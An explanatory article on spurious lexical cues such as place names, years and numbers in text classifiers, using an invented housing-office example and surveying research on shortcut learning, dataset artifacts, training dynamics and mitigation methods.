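# Spurious lexical cues in text classifiers: why models rely on place names and numbers, and how to test for it

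## What a spurious cue is and how it gets into training data

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, abusive or harmless, or reliable or unreliable news. Developers usually build one by collecting example texts, attaching the right label to each, and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its output mostly agrees with the labels. The algorithm works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has no information about why a text got its label. If a city name or a number happens to go with one label in the examples, it can reduce the classifier's error as readily as a genuine cue, which is a word or pattern that bears on the label for the reason the task intends. A word or pattern that goes with a label in the examples is a spurious cue if that link does not hold in the texts the classifier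 will be used on.

Suppose a housing office wants its staff to see urgent letters from tenants first, such as those reporting no heating or a ceiling coming down. It trains a classifier on 10,000 past letters, half of them marked urgent. The person who collected the letters took the urgent ones mainly from the Leeds branch and the others from branches all over the country. Most tenants don't name their city, but 400 of the letters mention Leeds, and 320 of those are urgent.

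| Invented training letters | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Leeds | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Do not mention Leeds | 4,680 | 4,920 | 9,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A crude classifier based on this table would mark a letter urgent if it mentions Leeds and not urgent otherwise. Its accuracy, the share of all letters it labels correctly, is (320 + 4,920) / 10,000, or 52.4%. Its precision, the share of letters marked urgent that are urgent, is 320 / 400, or 80%. Its recall, the share of urgent letters that it finds, is 320 / 5,000, or 6.4%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is about 0.12.

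Nobody would use that rule alone, but it can help a classifier that combines thousands of features. When the rest of a letter is ambiguous, "Leeds" makes the classifier more likely to choose the right label. A classifier that also uses "boiler" and "leak" might gain a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy from the city name, and its overall accuracy would not look unusual.

### Why a random test split hides the cue

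Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the labelled collection that they kept out of training. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on a spurious cue, because the cue goes with the same label about as often in the test set as in the training set. If the housing office draws its test letters at random from the same pile, about four in five of the Leeds test letters will be urgent too, and relying on "Leeds" will raise the test score.

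Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this type under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks (the shared test sets researchers use to compare models) but fails under more demanding conditions. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

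In their toy demonstration, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout. At least three rules would have worked equally well: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Testing on such images can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

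Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups on this basis. Some rules fit the training data. Some of those also fit a test set drawn from the same distribution, called an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but fail on the differing data. Collecting more data does not by itself help. A hundred thousand letters gathered in the same lopsided way would still show Leeds letters as urgent four times in five, with a smaller margin of error.

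### A definition, and what it leaves to judgement

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, state the idea formally. Let f(x) equal 1 if a text x contains some feature, such as the word "Leeds", and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution that produced the training examples, and D* the distribution for the task that the developers want to solve. The feature is an artifact, their term for a spurious cue, if f(x) correlates with the label in D and does not correlate with it in D*. For the letters:

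- in D, P(urgent | Leeds) = 0.80, while P(urgent) = 0.50;
- in D*, P(urgent | Leeds) = P(urgent).

The first line comes from counting. The second is an assumption about the letters that will arrive once the classifier is running and every branch forwards its post in the ordinary way. The training data can't confirm that assumption. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call D* ideal and hypothetical, and they note that sampling from it usually costs too much. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Real shifts often weaken or reverse a correlation instead of removing it, so spuriousness is a matter of degree.

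So no word is spurious in itself. If the Leeds flats really were in worse repair than the others, the city name would carry information in D* as well. The office might then want to use it, or might refuse to because it thinks tenants in Hull deserve the same attention for the same burst pipe. Similarly, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review is good evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film, but it is a spurious cue when the task is to judge sentiment from the prose.

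In the stricter statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found very few who relied on a causal definition. Most used four practical criteria: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does social or ethical harm. These criteria can conflict, and a correlation can generalise without being causal. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the moon's phase, so one dependably predicts the other although neither causes the other. The definition by two distributions is based on generalisation, which suits testing because new data can refute its claims, but it does not count a stable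 cue as spurious even if the cue is unfair.

### Correlation, use and harm

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a word correlates with the label, whether the trained model uses the word, and whether that use does harm. Each needs its own evidence. Counting how often the word appears with each label in the training data shows whether the two correlate. Finding out whether the model uses the word requires an experiment on the trained model, such as changing the word and checking whether the prediction changes. Harm depends on the texts the model will classify and the consequences of a wrong label.

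A model may not rely on a pattern even when the pattern correlates strongly with a label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models from the late 2010s, on the same dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another, the premise. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. They found ten surface patterns in the data that correlated with a label. They then removed each pattern from a sample of examples, kept the relation between the sentences the same, and measured how far the model's predicted probability fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten,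 but neither model met the test for relying on it. Counting patterns in the training data could not have shown which ones each model relied on, since both models learned from the same data.

A classifier can also use a spurious cue without causing harm. If the housing office used its classifier only on letters collected exactly as the old ones were, "Leeds" would keep helping it. Once ordinary post arrives, the classifier may move a Leeds tenant's question about parking permits up the queue. That matters little until enough such letters delay the response to a broken boiler in Hull.

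### Words that matter without settling the label

The city name is clearly spurious, because swapping Leeds for Bradford doesn't change how urgent a letter is. Many other words that researchers call spurious can affect the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes these cases using two quantities from the theory of causation.

The probability of necessity is the probability that replacing the word with another that fits would change the label, given a text that contains the word and has the label. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that inserting the word would produce the label, given a text that lacks the word and has a different label. Both depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency.

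A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since removing "Spielberg" leaves the review as favourable as before. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Suppose a premise describes a sum that compounds over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, and removing "not" would change it, but many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. A good classifier therefore has to use the word, but should not rely on it alone. Place names mostly score low on both measures, as directors' names do. Numbers are harder to categorise because the unit, and even the figure, can matter. For example, "no heating for 20 days" may be urgent when "no heating for 20 minutes" is not.

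The same paper traces the two types of correlation to different origins. "Titanic" may go with praise only because of how the data was collected, if a search engine returns favourable reviews of famous films. "Not" goes with negative sentiment partly because it changes what a sentence means. In NLI data, negation goes with contradiction for both reasons, because it changes a sentence's meaning and because the crowd workers who wrote the examples tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction.

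Necessary words such as "not" are harder to test than a director's name, because swapping them should change the prediction. The alternative is to keep the cue fixed and vary everything else, but this creates other problems. Joshi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model on sentence pairs that share most of their words but whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from the development portion of its own dataset and 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built test set. The latter also used constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar grammar rather than shared words.

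Eisenstein (2022) concludes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task, and this seems to be right. The paper tests the alternative of calling every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, which is similar to what Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 because context can reverse the force of any word. The test uses a miniature grammar of restaurant remarks. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, but replacing the food usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing the adjective often flips it. For no word in the grammar to carry information about sentiment, praise would have to be equally common for every dish, and writers would have to phrase exactly half of their praise as denied complaint ("wasn't disappointing") and half of their complaints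 as denied praise. People don't write this way, so nearly every word in the language would count as a spurious cue, including "amazing".

### How place names, numbers and stock phrases come to mark a label

The Leeds letters went wrong because someone collected one class in one place and the other class elsewhere. Any text feature that differs between the two places then predicts the label, whether it is a city, a newswire dateline or a house phrase. News datasets are prone to this. In the corpus of 44,898 articles audited in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), the subject field alone predicts the label without error.

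Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured how much a classifier can gain from recognising the source. They used a large collection that gives every article its website's reliability rating. A RoBERTa classifier reached 96.9% accuracy on a random split, but average accuracy fell to 80.4% when no website appeared in both training and test data. They then shuffled the ratings among the websites, so that "reliable" marked only an arbitrary set of sites, and accuracy on the random split was still 95.0%. A classifier can therefore score about 95% on such a split without learning anything about reliability.

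The labelling rule can also explicitly mention the cue. The COVID-19 dataset in *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) shows how numbers come to mark a class this way, and its real and fake items also come from different sources. It holds 10,700 English posts and articles, 5,600 real and 5,100 fake. The fake items came from fact-checking websites and social media. The real ones came from 14 official or verified Twitter accounts, including those of the World Health Organization and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet from these accounts and marked it as real if it contained useful information on the disease "such as numbers, dates, vaccine progress, government policies, hotspots". Items in the fake class did not have to contain such information and were included if fact-checking had shown them to be untrue.

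The vocabulary of the posts reflects the collection rule. Excluding function words, the ten most frequent tokens in the real posts include "cases", "tests", "number", "total", "confirmed" and "states". The fake list has "trump", "video" and "says" instead. Real posts are also longer, averaging 32 words against 22 for fake ones. Patwa and colleagues split the collection 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, and trained a support vector machine, a standard method that here adds up a weight for each word. It reached an F1 of 93.46% on the validation set and 93.32% on the test set. They correctly take the close agreement as a sign that the two sets have similar distributions. Both sets also follow the same collection rule.

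The word "cases" could be a useful cue for separating health agencies' bulletins from rumours that have already gone viral, but it is a poor cue for judging whether a claim is true. A rumour with an invented count of confirmed cases would share the vocabulary of the real class, and a true remark from an ordinary user might share that of the fake class. Patwa and colleagues did not test whether the support vector machine relied on the word.

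Narrow sampling has a similar effect even when both classes come from one platform. If every flood report in a training set dates from one summer in one county, the county's name and the year will become cues for floods. This problem has been documented in data on abusive language. At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so researchers who need examples often search for topics likely to attract abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used set of 16,165 tweets collected this way. Many were about whether women should commentate on football, and the words "commentator", "football" and "sport" occurred almost exclusively in abusive tweets. The researchers trained a classifier on the set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although a manual check found that at most 5%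 were.

Wiegand and colleagues found other cues with the same origin. In a dataset drawn from selected Facebook pages, common Arabic personal names were strongly associated with abuse. In the football dataset, a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could treat that person's phrasing as a sign of racism.

Years can be spurious cues, just as place names can. Zhou and colleagues trained simple word-weighting classifiers on two collections of reliable and unreliable news. "2018" was among the five strongest predictors of reliable news in one collection and of unreliable news in the other. A year has no fixed relation to reliability, so each classifier had learned a chance pattern in how its collection was put together.

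When annotators write the examples as well as label them, they introduce stock phrases, as the NLI crowd workers did with negation. When a language model writes the examples, they reflect its habits instead. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for news stories on given topics in the style of *The New York Times*. They estimated that 68% of the stories were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. The three generated examples they print for the topic "federal budget" all open with Washington D.C. and include a sum in the billions or trillions. The genuine articles printed beside them are about Detroit's debts and the Postal Service's finances. A classifier trained on the generated stories could learn to recognise stories about the federal budget by the capital's name and a very large number.

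That model is out of date, and asking for varied locations in the prompt made the stories more diverse, but later models also produce spurious cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that the capitalised word "There" predicts the entailment label in NLI examples written by language models, but not in the human-written comparison data. The models may have copied this pattern from examples in their prompts. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not do the task as intended, transferred much better from one model's examples to another's than to the human-written set. The models' text seems to share some patterns, so a test set written by one model may contain the same cues as training data written by another.

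## Why training makes a classifier rely on place names and numbers

Training changes a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, averaged over the training examples. Most text classifiers use cross-entropy, also called log loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the classifier rely on any word that helps predict the labels, whether that word is a genuine or a spurious cue.

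Half the letters in the housing office's data are urgent, so a classifier that ignores the text does best by giving every letter a 0.5 probability of being urgent. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A classifier that uses only the word "Leeds" does best by giving letters that mention Leeds a probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.4875, which are the shares of urgent letters in each group in the table. Its average loss is 0.685. The reduction is small because only 4% of the letters mention Leeds. On those 400 letters, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.500.

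### What the city name adds to one letter

The log-odds of a label are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Zero means even odds, and positive values mean the label is more likely than not. If words occur independently within each class, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, equal to the logarithm of how many times more common it is in urgent letters than in the others. "Leeds" appears in 6.4% of the urgent letters (320 of 5,000) and 1.6% of the others (80 of 5,000). That makes it four times as common in urgent letters, so it adds ln 4, or 1.39.

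Take a Leeds tenant's letter about parking permits, in which the remaining words add up to −1.0:

- without the city name, the log-odds are −1.0 and the probability that the letter is urgent is 0.27;
- with the city name, the log-odds are −1.0 + 1.39 = 0.39 and the probability is 0.60.

The city name has moved the letter into the urgent pile. It will do the same to any letter in which the scores of the other words add up to between −1.39 and 0.

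Real words do not occur independently, and most classifiers learn all their weights together. Logistic regression, a standard method that also adds up one weight per word, reaches its lowest loss when the predicted probabilities for the 400 Leeds letters add up to 320. If the other words already produce that total, the weight for "Leeds" can be zero. Otherwise, its weight makes up the difference left by the genuine cues, which helps as long as the data stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can reduce the error on data from the training distribution.

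Filling gaps can't fully explain why classifiers use shortcuts. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that in many benchmark tasks the genuine feature completely determines the label, as the hair in a photograph determines whether someone is blond. The best possible classifier would ignore the shortcut, yet ordinary training still produces classifiers that use it. Several theories attribute this to how training proceeds, but most of their evidence comes from images and artificial data.

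### Simple and available features

One theory is that training tends to produce simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values fall into five bands, alternating between the classes, needs four.

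To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, but shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so they were capable of learning them.

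The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, which fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature.

Shah and colleagues used artificial vectors and composite images, such as a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, and they only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on such artificial datasets to the lack of a rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Applying these results to text is still an analogy. Spotting "Leeds" takes a single check, whereas recognising that "the heating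 is no longer a problem" is not a complaint requires combining several words.

Features can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated inputs from two hidden values, a core feature and a shortcut, and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. Even the best possible classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut when both features carry information, so they measured how much more a network relied on it.

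When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, networks over-relied on it, even though it predicted the label 85% of the time and the core feature did so 90% of the time. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear models showed little. The researchers' theoretical analysis is consistent with this, though it covers only very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations.

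Hermann and colleagues also summarise a result from *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). When two image features were equally predictive, models mostly came to represent whichever one a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. A pretrained language model already represents much about a text before fine-tuning, so this result suggests that a fine-tuned classifier is more likely to use the features that were easiest to read from the pretrained model.

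### How an early cue holds back the others

Learning one feature early makes the remaining features harder to learn under cross-entropy loss, because each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. For an urgent letter, the gap is 0.5 when the predicted probability is 0.5, and falls to 0.2 once "Leeds" has raised the probability to 0.8. If every Leeds letter had been urgent, the weight on "Leeds" could have kept growing, and at log-odds of 4 the gap would be about 0.02. The words "ceiling" and "collapsed" in the same letter would then receive less than a twentieth of their original adjustment.

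*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this effect for very wide networks with two classes and two features whose learning interacts. In this setting, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

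They also trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images. A penalty on large outputs, which limits how confident the network can become, raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The penalised network had still learned the colour, but it was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. This fits the theory, but the researchers chose their settings with access to the test environment, and they acknowledge that such access can't be assumed in general.

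LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out the whole course of training for a small case. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts the label alone, much as "not" reverses the sentiment of "disappointing". The third value is a spurious cue that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights using small random batches of examples.

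After a very short initial phase, the network's weights on the cue grow exponentially. Its weights on the genuine feature also start to grow, but their contribution starts out about √d times smaller. Soon the network uses the cue to classify most examples confidently, and it barely learns the genuine feature for the rest of training. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it does not. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the genuine rule if the cue were absent.

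The proof requires exceptions to the cue to become vanishingly rare as d grows. With a larger, fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show part of the network learning the genuine rule later on, while another part keeps the cue. For a simplified model with one hidden unit, they derive the rate at which the genuine feature grows once the cue has settled:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ) / λ)

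The genuine feature grows at a rate of 0.44 beside a cue that fails in 20% of cases, but at 0.09, about five times more slowly, beside one that fails in 1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a theorem showing that very wide networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training if it is the stronger feature.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, a method that scales the step for each weight separately, and the choice of training method may affect how much a model relies on spurious cues. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial data in which models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied heavily on a simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the complex genuine one. But Adam does not always help. Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to it made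 no improvement in their simplest example. Puli and colleagues used Adam to train their ordinary classifier on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the spurious cue. The classifier's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and cue it handled worst, was only 60.1%.

### Memorising the exceptions

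An imperfect cue has exceptions, such as the 80 Leeds letters that were not urgent. A classifier can rely on the cue and still fit these letters by memorising them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit every training example can improve average accuracy but raise the error on minority groups, where the cue is misleading.

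One possible explanation is that training favours models that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses a clean, common cue needs to memorise only the exceptions. In simulations and on two image datasets, the effect depended on how many examples fit the cue relative to the exceptions, and on how clearly the cue stood out from noise.

Puli and colleagues show that a small model can fail in the same way. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each made up of 300 values. One value always equalled the label. A second, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 values were random noise. The classifier classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

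They argue that this happens because training favours large margins. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, long training with cross-entropy leads towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The genuine feature needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin, while the shortcut needs only 0.1. The shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, but small weights on the noise can correct them because each exception has its own random pattern. In the Leeds letters, that noise could be a tenant's surname or an odd misspelling. The correction works only on the training examples, and accuracy on new exceptions was about 30%.

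This seems to contradict the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models show little bias. The likely reason is that their inputs contained only the two features, whereas ordinary text also contains plenty of separate noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

The gradient-starvation and large-margin theories are hard to tell apart by testing their remedies, because the same remedy can fit both. Pezeshki and colleagues derived a penalty on large outputs from the gradient-starvation theory, but the penalty also makes margins more even, which is the remedy suggested by the large-margin theory. Puli and colleagues found that the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 60.1% to 69.9%, and either theory could explain the improvement. The large-margin theory also fits CivilComments imperfectly, because it assumes that the genuine feature determines the label,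 and people disagree about which comments are toxic.

### Why names and numerals are easy to use

None of these experiments compared place names or numerals with other words, but the theories suggest three reasons why they so often become cues. The first is that their form rarely varies. Almost everyone spells "Leeds" the same way, so all 400 mentions adjust the same weights. Tenants report a broken boiler in dozens of ways, such as "no hot water" or "radiators stone cold", so each phrase appears in fewer examples.

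A name's link to a label also depends little on context. In the training letters, "Leeds" is associated with urgency wherever it appears, whereas "heating" may appear in a complaint, a question or a thank-you note. Finally, a name or a year often comes mostly from a few sources and becomes linked to their label. "Leeds" became linked to urgency through the branch that supplied most of the urgent letters.

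Numbers fit this description less well. If an exact sum such as £4,317.22 appears in only one letter, it can help a model memorise that letter but can't serve as a general cue. Years and round figures do recur, and so does a high density of digits, as in the health agencies' posts about case counts.

A single mention of a place name or number is a small part of a long text, so it should have less influence on a classifier that averages over every word. How much less depends on the training method.

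### A strength score for each feature

An experiment from August 2026 tested which of two features a classifier follows when both predict the label perfectly. It covered 37 features of text, each with two opposite values. One was whether a passage is dense with exact numbers, and another was an incidental mention of a specific city. Others concerned style, structure or content, such as hedging, storytelling or lying. For most pairs, one language model wrote passages with all four combinations of values and a second model checked them. The classifier trained on two opposite combinations and then had to label the other two. In the example of language and code:

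| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, class X | Held out |
| Prose | Held out | Training, class Y |

If the classifier puts Spanish prose in class X, it has learned to recognise the language, whereas putting it in class Y means it has learned to tell code from prose. The author ran each of the 663 usable pairs with both possible pairings of values. The main tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The author fine-tuned it and also trained probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a larger model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The main probe used the average of these activations over the passage.

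One number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most outcomes. If features A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, the classifier's average log-odds in favour of A on the held-out passages are roughly s_A − s_B, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs predicted the winning feature in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

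The language of a passage and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. One classifier was fine-tuned on passages in which emotional tone always went with lying. When given an unemotional passage that attributed the tides to underground clockwork engines, it put the passage in the class for unemotional, truthful passages, with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1.

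For probes, a short derivation explains why a single score works. Let the average activations of a passage be a baseline μ, plus or minus a vector u for feature A, plus or minus a vector v for feature B. The two training classes then have means μ + u + v and μ − u − v. A simple probe measures a passage's position along the line between them, which has the direction u + v. A held-out passage with A's first value and B's second has mean μ + u − v. Its position relative to the baseline is

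(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

The mixed terms cancel, so the probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. |u|² acts as the strength of A. The probes' measured strengths matched this account well.

Activations were a poorer guide to which features a fine-tuned classifier would rely on. Fine-tuned classifiers were much more sensitive than the activations would suggest to planted markers, such as a fixed word or random string inserted once. The author suspects, but has not confirmed, that a fine-tuned model can attend to a single marker that averaging would dilute for a probe. A city named once in a long letter might therefore be a weak cue for a probe but a strong one for a fine-tuned classifier. The feature rankings from probing and fine-tuning agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier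 towards it but had little effect on a probe.

The author also added counterexamples to the training data, in which the two features disagree and the label follows the weaker one. Their effect depended on how many there were, not on their share of the data. If this holds elsewhere, an office training on 100,000 letters would need no more counterexamples than one training on 10,000.

In another test, the author added all of one held-out combination to the training data, again labelled by the weaker feature. This moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 units of log-odds towards the intended feature. The classifier then labelled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, and these failures mostly involved features such as lying.

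A single strength score for each feature does not fully predict which feature a model will rely on, because the pairing of features in the training data also matters. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones relied on mood. When the pairing was reversed, so that the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, the model relied on confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label.

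The author doubts the study's rigour because AI agents did most of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest concern is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. The test is also harsher than the Leeds case, because the test's two features always indicate the same label in the original training data.

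### Spurious words move next to genuine ones

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examined how fine-tuning changes a model's representation of the cue word. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related words usually have similar embeddings. The researchers gave RoBERTa single words before and after fine-tuning and looked up each word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar embeddings.

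In one experiment, Amazon reviews were filtered so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Fine-tuning changed the neighbours of "movie", the words the model represents most similarly, from words such as "film" and "music" to words such as "disappointing" and "flawed". The neighbours of a place name changed in the same way without any filtering. In Jigsaw, a set of comments labelled for toxicity, "Canada" had a bias ratio of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the comments mentioning it had the same label. After fine-tuning, its neighbours changed from "Spain", "Australia" and "California" to words such as "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid".

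The researchers measured this movement with a spurious score. They took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, ran both lists through a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data, and averaged the change in predicted probability. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which the filtering did not target, scored 0.03 both times.

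There may be no clean data for training a reference classifier, in which case the researchers used the fine-tuned model instead, although it may have learned the same spurious cues. Human annotators judged half of the ten highest-scoring words in the Jigsaw dataset to be spurious, and "Canada" scored highest among those.

Their repair method, NFL (short for "doN't Forget your Language"), limits how much fine-tuning can change the pretrained model. They tested four versions on the Amazon reviews. The last column below gives accuracy on unfiltered reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

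| Training method | Accuracy on filtered reviews | Accuracy on unfiltered reviews with a cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Freeze the language model | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalise changes to its word representations | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalise changes to its weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Freeze it and train added prompt vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

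Penalising changes to the weights recovered most of the lost accuracy while barely reducing accuracy on the filtered reviews. This supports the idea that the changed embeddings contribute to the problem, but does not prove it, because the penalty also restricts everything else that fine-tuning might change. The neighbour lists also come from words in isolation, which may behave differently in a sentence. NFL relies on the pretrained model being a safe starting point, so it leaves in place any associations with names learned in pretraining.

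### Whether generative classifiers avoid the cue

The classifiers discussed so far are mostly discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates how probable the text is under each label and chooses the label with the highest result. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argued, mainly from evidence on images, that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on text and found the opposite in most of their comparisons.

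The first experiment used artificial data and two small networks of similar size, one generative and one discriminative. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse on the minority groups, where the feature and label disagreed, and more data did not fully close the gap. In the next experiment, a language model rewrote film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. When 90% of the positive training sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean, a generative classifier based on GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, while BERT, the discriminative model, reached about 27%.

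The Leeds calculation shows a possible reason. A simple generative classifier adds ln 4 for the city name because it compares how often the word occurs under each label, whether or not the other words are enough to determine the label. A discriminative classifier can give "Leeds" less weight if the rest of the letter is enough, but it often fails to do so, for the reasons given in the theories above.

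Kasa and colleagues also tested two "pseudo-generative" models on CivilComments. During training, these models learn to predict missing or following words, including a label placed after the text. When classifying, they predict only the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
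| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked model, pseudo-generative | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

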